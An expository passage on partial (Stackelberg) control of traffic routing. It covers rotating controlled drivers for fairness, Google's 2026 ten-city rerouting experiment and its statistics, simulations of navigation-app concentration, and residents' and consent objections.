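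Averages over a whole network can hide such thresholds, which may differ between bottlenecks. The example also depends on the traffic at this ramp. Wang and colleagues fitted their delay functions to 415 runs of a traffic simulator, and the predicted lane choices closely matched those in 320 more runs. They did not use measurements from a real road, and they warn that the functions suit free-flowing traffic better than long queues.

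They also considered partly altruistic vehicles, which weigh their own delay against the harm they do to others. With these vehicles, total delay levels off above the optimum, however many there are. In a second example with one type of automated vehicle and one type of human driver, the improvement came between 65 and 70 per cent. With several types of each, it began only near 75 per cent and was complete at about 80.

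### Who takes the slow road

People may not want to buy a car or keep an app that slows them down for the benefit of others. In the first example of Wang and colleagues, the automated vehicles' own delay rises sharply while total delay falls, and drops again only after the optimum. The method of Brown, Nadendla and Das leaves the slower routes to the travellers who trust it most. LLF, by design, assigns the traffic it controls to the slowest routes.

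One remedy is to rotate the controlled vehicles between slow and fast routes, so that each road carries the same load every day but not always the same people. Jamróz and Kucharski cite such work by Kashmiri and Lo (2022), which combines optimal flows with equal average travel times over many days.

On Pigou's links, the leader's share of the traffic limits how much it can rotate users between the links. If the leader controls everyone, each user can alternate between the slow link, with latency 1, and the other link, with latency 1/2, for an average of 3/4. If it controls only half of the traffic, all of that half must take the slow link every day, so rotation is impossible. If it controls three quarters, each controlled user takes the slow link on two days out of three and has an average latency of 5/6, while the selfish users have a latency of 1/2 every day.

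Rotation therefore divides the burden fairly among the controlled users, but it cannot remove their disadvantage, because selfish users always take the quickest routes. The controlled users are still better off than they would be without a leader, when everyone's delay would be 1, but each would gain by leaving the scheme.

The burden is lighter when latencies are steep and few vehicles have to detour. With latencies 1 and x¹⁰, a leader who controls everyone has to send each user over the slow link only about one day in five, and the average delay is 0.285. If the leader controls half the users, they take the slow link on 43 per cent of days and their average delay is 0.48, less than half their delay at the selfish equilibrium. The selfish users average 0.09, so a leader who depends on volunteers would probably have to offer them something more, such as the payments that Sharon and colleagues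 had in mind for joining a toll scheme.

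## 2026: a rerouting experiment in ten US cities

In 2026 a team from Google and the University of California, Berkeley, reported a test of partial control on real traffic in *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*, published in *Nature Cities*. For six months the team had changed how Google Maps chose routes in Atlanta, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles, Miami, New York, Philadelphia, Salt Lake City, San Francisco and Seattle. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in Google's own account of the work, *The power of collaboration*, call it the first large-scale, real-world study of using navigation platforms to improve traffic. Fewer than 2 per cent of observed trips received a different recommendation, yet traffic on the targeted roads sped up by about 2 per cent.

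### A toll that only the app counts

In each city the team selected roughly 100 road segments with recurring bottlenecks or heavy peak traffic. On treatment days, the app added a penalty to these segments when it compared routes. Suppose a driver's usual route crosses a targeted segment and takes 20 minutes, while another route takes 21. If the app counts the segment as two minutes slower than it is, it recommends the other route. If the other route takes 25 minutes, it still recommends the usual one. The penalty influences route recommendations as a toll would, but drivers pay nothing. The app also preferred alternatives that used similar types of road.

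Drivers lose little from such a change if traffic is near a selfish equilibrium, because all the routes in use between two places take about equally long. The gain comes from the delay they no longer cause other drivers. Michael Manville, a professor of urban planning at UCLA who did not take part in the study, expects a "not gigantic but noticeable result" when a few vehicles avoid a road on the verge of a long delay. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) quotes the remark from a report by the news site SFGate.

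### Why the team switched whole cities

Companies usually test a change to an app on a random group of users and compare them with the rest. On congested roads this comparison can be misleading, because both groups share the same roads. On Pigou's links, with latencies 1 and x, all selfish users take the second link and have a delay of 1. If an app moves a random tenth of them to the constant link, their delay is still 1, while the delay of the others falls to 0.9. Comparing the two groups would suggest that rerouting makes trips 11 per cent slower, although it has reduced the average delay by 9 per cent without increasing anyone's delay.

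*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in computer networks, where the two groups' traffic competes for capacity.

The Google team therefore switched each city as a whole between modified and ordinary routing from day to day, so the comparison includes the benefit to drivers whose routes did not change and to those who do not use the app. Frequent switching also keeps seasonal changes in traffic from distorting the result, as they could if each routing ran for three months in turn. But one day's routing can influence the next day's traffic. If drivers find a motorway unusually clear on Tuesday under the modified routing and return to it on Wednesday, a control day, Wednesday's traffic is no longer what it would have been without the experiment.

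### Small gains on many roads

Arora and Kreidieh report these median effects, averaged across cities:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Speed on targeted segments | about +2% |
| Fuel consumption rate on targeted segments | −0.5% to −1.0% |
| Speed on all affected segments | about +0.35% |
| Speed on all affected segments at peak times | +0.5% |

The affected segments include both the roads that traffic left and the roads it was diverted to, so the gain on the targeted roads outweighed any loss elsewhere. In Atlanta, traffic moved from the central highway to a larger number of roads, mostly around the edge of the region, and each of these had a smaller increase in traffic.

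SFGate also reports that travel times fell by 0.7 per cent, or about 13 seconds on a half-hour trip. The effect was largest in cities such as Los Angeles, where the team targeted highways and speeds rose by about 4.6 per cent. The reported emissions savings are small for a large city. Arora and Kreidieh mention potential savings of thousands of tons of CO₂ equivalent per city per year, whereas SFGate gives about 1,000 metric tons a year, which it equates to the emissions of about 200 vehicles.

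The team estimated the effects with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which fits effects for whole cities and for particular hours together, so that each estimate also draws on the data for the others. If the data for one city at 8 a.m. are noisy and the effect there looks unusually large, the model pulls that estimate towards the others. The model produces a posterior distribution for each effect, which shows how probable each possible size is, given the data and the model.

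Arora and Kreidieh plot these distributions and call the improvements statistically significant, but they give no numerical uncertainty intervals. They describe the results for all affected segments as "more diffuse but still positive", so the 0.35 per cent figure is less certain than the 2 per cent on targeted segments. Because each city's estimate depends partly on the others, the ten similar results are weaker evidence than they would be if they came from separate experiments.

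A fee for driving can have a much larger effect. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* that average speeds in the central business district rose by 15 per cent after the city introduced an entry fee. But a fee can also persuade people not to drive there, whereas the app only changed their routes.

### How the app differs from a Stackelberg leader

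Google acted much like the leader in the theory. It set its routing rule first, aimed to reduce delay for everyone, redirected only a small share of the traffic and left other drivers free to respond. But it did not compute an optimal flow, which both LLF and Scale require, and its users could ignore the advice, as in the trust models of Brown and colleagues. It also looked for alternatives that took about as long as the usual route, while LLF sends the leader's traffic over the slowest routes.

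Other drivers may not have had time to respond either. On the two links with latencies 1 and 2x, selfish users put half of the traffic on each, for a total latency of 1. If an app moves 2 per cent of all traffic to the constant link, the total falls to 0.981 at first, but it returns to 1 once other users switch to the second link. An experiment that switches every day could measure the initial fall but miss the later rise.

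The size of the lasting gain would depend on the app's share of all traffic, which is larger than the share of trips it changed. In the example, the users who refill the second link come from the constant link. If all of those users followed the app, it could keep them on the constant link, but it would then control more than half of the traffic, which is the threshold for this pair of links. In a city, the drivers most able to undo the diversion are those who do not use the app. Leaving the modified routing on for several months in some cities would show whether these drivers undo the diversion.

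Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the study at Berkeley, told SFGate that "if you are too successful, then more people will start driving", which would cancel the improvement. The basic model excludes this possibility because it fixes the total traffic. Bayen gives it as the reason the team made only marginal changes.

The experiment does not test Roughgarden's bound of 1/α, which limits total latency relative to the optimum, because it compared two ways of routing without computing the optimum. If we take α to be 2 per cent, the bound allows a total latency of 50 times the optimum. Correa and colleagues report ratios of at most 1.15 on realistic road networks with no leader, so the ten cities would almost certainly have stayed within the bound whatever routing the app used. The theorem also concerns LLF on parallel links, and a city's road network does not have that structure. Even on parallel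 links, ten favourable results could not establish a worst-case guarantee.

If the ratio of 1.15 holds for these cities, full control of every car would reduce total travel time by at most 13 per cent. A reduction of 0.7 per cent is therefore a reasonable result from changing fewer than one recommendation in fifty, provided the reduction lasts.

### What simulations had suggested

A 2016 study in *Nature Communications* modelled the morning rush in five cities using mobile phone data. It assigned routes centrally and varied the weight given to the common good, much as Chen and Kempe varied users' altruism. Moderate weights were enough to cut total travel time significantly. The Register's *Big data boffins crunch GPS traces* (2016) reported that such altruistic routing is good for everyone, though the altruistic drivers probably still fare worst. The study estimated what a planner could achieve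 by influencing all routes, so its savings do not predict what an app that changes 2 per cent of routes would achieve.

Google's earlier simulation of Salt Lake City instead measured how much drivers benefit from ordinary navigation. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that users saved 6.5 per cent of their travel time on average, and 12.5 per cent if the app changed their original route. Better information can therefore help individual drivers far more than the ten-city experiment did, even if each of them uses it selfishly.

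The benefit to the city may shrink when most drivers follow the same kind of advice. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. They estimated trips from GPS data and requested routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They raised the share of drivers who follow a service from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten. The other drivers took the fastest route, with small random errors to imitate imperfect knowledge.

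As adoption grew, the number of different roads in use first rose by at most about 1 per cent, then began to fall once adoption passed 25 to 50 per cent, depending on the city and the service. The table compares full adoption with no adoption in heavy traffic, and its ranges cover the different services. Major roads make up only about 6 per cent of the network.

| City | Fall in number of roads used | Share of CO₂ emissions on major roads, no adoption | Share at full adoption |
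|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 18% | 36% |
| Milan | 4–7% | 10% | 26% |
| Rome | 10–14% | 26% | 34% |

Concentration did not always raise emissions. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut them by 19 to 22 per cent at full adoption, apparently because they moved traffic onto major roads that had been lightly used. In Rome, the services sent more cars to already busy roads. Emissions there were lowest at adoption rates between 20 and 70 per cent. At full adoption, they were 2 per cent higher with Google Maps and 9 per cent higher with Bing Maps than with no adoption. TomTom's eco-routing, which accounts for fuel use, followed a similar pattern to the other services.

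These simulations used routes for typical traffic conditions. An app that reacts to live traffic might spread drivers more evenly, so drivers may be less concentrated in practice than in the simulations.

Cornacchia and colleagues assume that the services choose the best route for each request separately. They argue that a service cannot achieve a system optimum because it can neither enforce nor predict compliance. The ten-city experiment suggests that an app can still disperse some traffic and reduce delay without enforcing compliance, which does not contradict their argument.

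### Residential streets and consent

Residents had objected to navigation apps long before the experiment. The Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* (2015) described how Google Maps and Waze were sending cars around congested freeways and through residential areas such as Sherman Oaks. Sanders (2018) reported in *Why traffic apps make congestion worse* that many cities were closing streets to non-residents at commuting times and that residents were putting up fake detour signs.

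Bayen had helped model the problem in Los Angeles with Jérôme Thai and Nicolas Laurent-Brouty. In their work, quoted by Boing Boing (2018), total vehicle miles fell as the number of app users grew, but the share of drivers spending 10 to 20 minutes on low-capacity roads rose sharply. These roads normally carry so little traffic that even a modest diversion can congest them.

An accidental diversion in Scotland, unrelated to the experiment, had this effect in September 2026. Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road, as closed and sent drivers down a single-track country road. Loupia (2026), in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, reports that residents of three villages could not leave their homes.

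The experiment addressed part of the objection by having the app prioritize alternatives with similar types of road. Arora and Kreidieh also say that the peripheral roads kept higher average speeds even with more vehicles on them. But they give no separate figures for residential streets, and residents may object to noise or danger from extra cars even if traffic keeps moving.

Cities can also tell the apps about local restrictions. KALW (2017), a San Francisco radio station, reported that Fremont, California, had joined a programme in which cities share road closures and new signs with Waze and receive traffic data in return. Waze soon stopped sending drivers past one new sign, but Google Maps took more than three months to do the same, although Google owns both apps.

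Smith (2026) objected in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* that drivers had not agreed to take part. Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the drivers or the city authorities. Arora and Kreidieh stress that the alternative routes had similar travel times and that other drivers benefited too, including those who do not use the app, but they do not say how much time the rerouted drivers gained or lost. A driver would need to know this before agreeing.

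A California bill described in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 2015* (2026) would require the state's transport department to report by January 2028 on how navigation apps affect local streets, safety and emergency services, and whether they merely move congestion elsewhere. The department could recommend rules on sharing data with cities, respecting local access restrictions, and putting safety and emissions ahead of small time savings.
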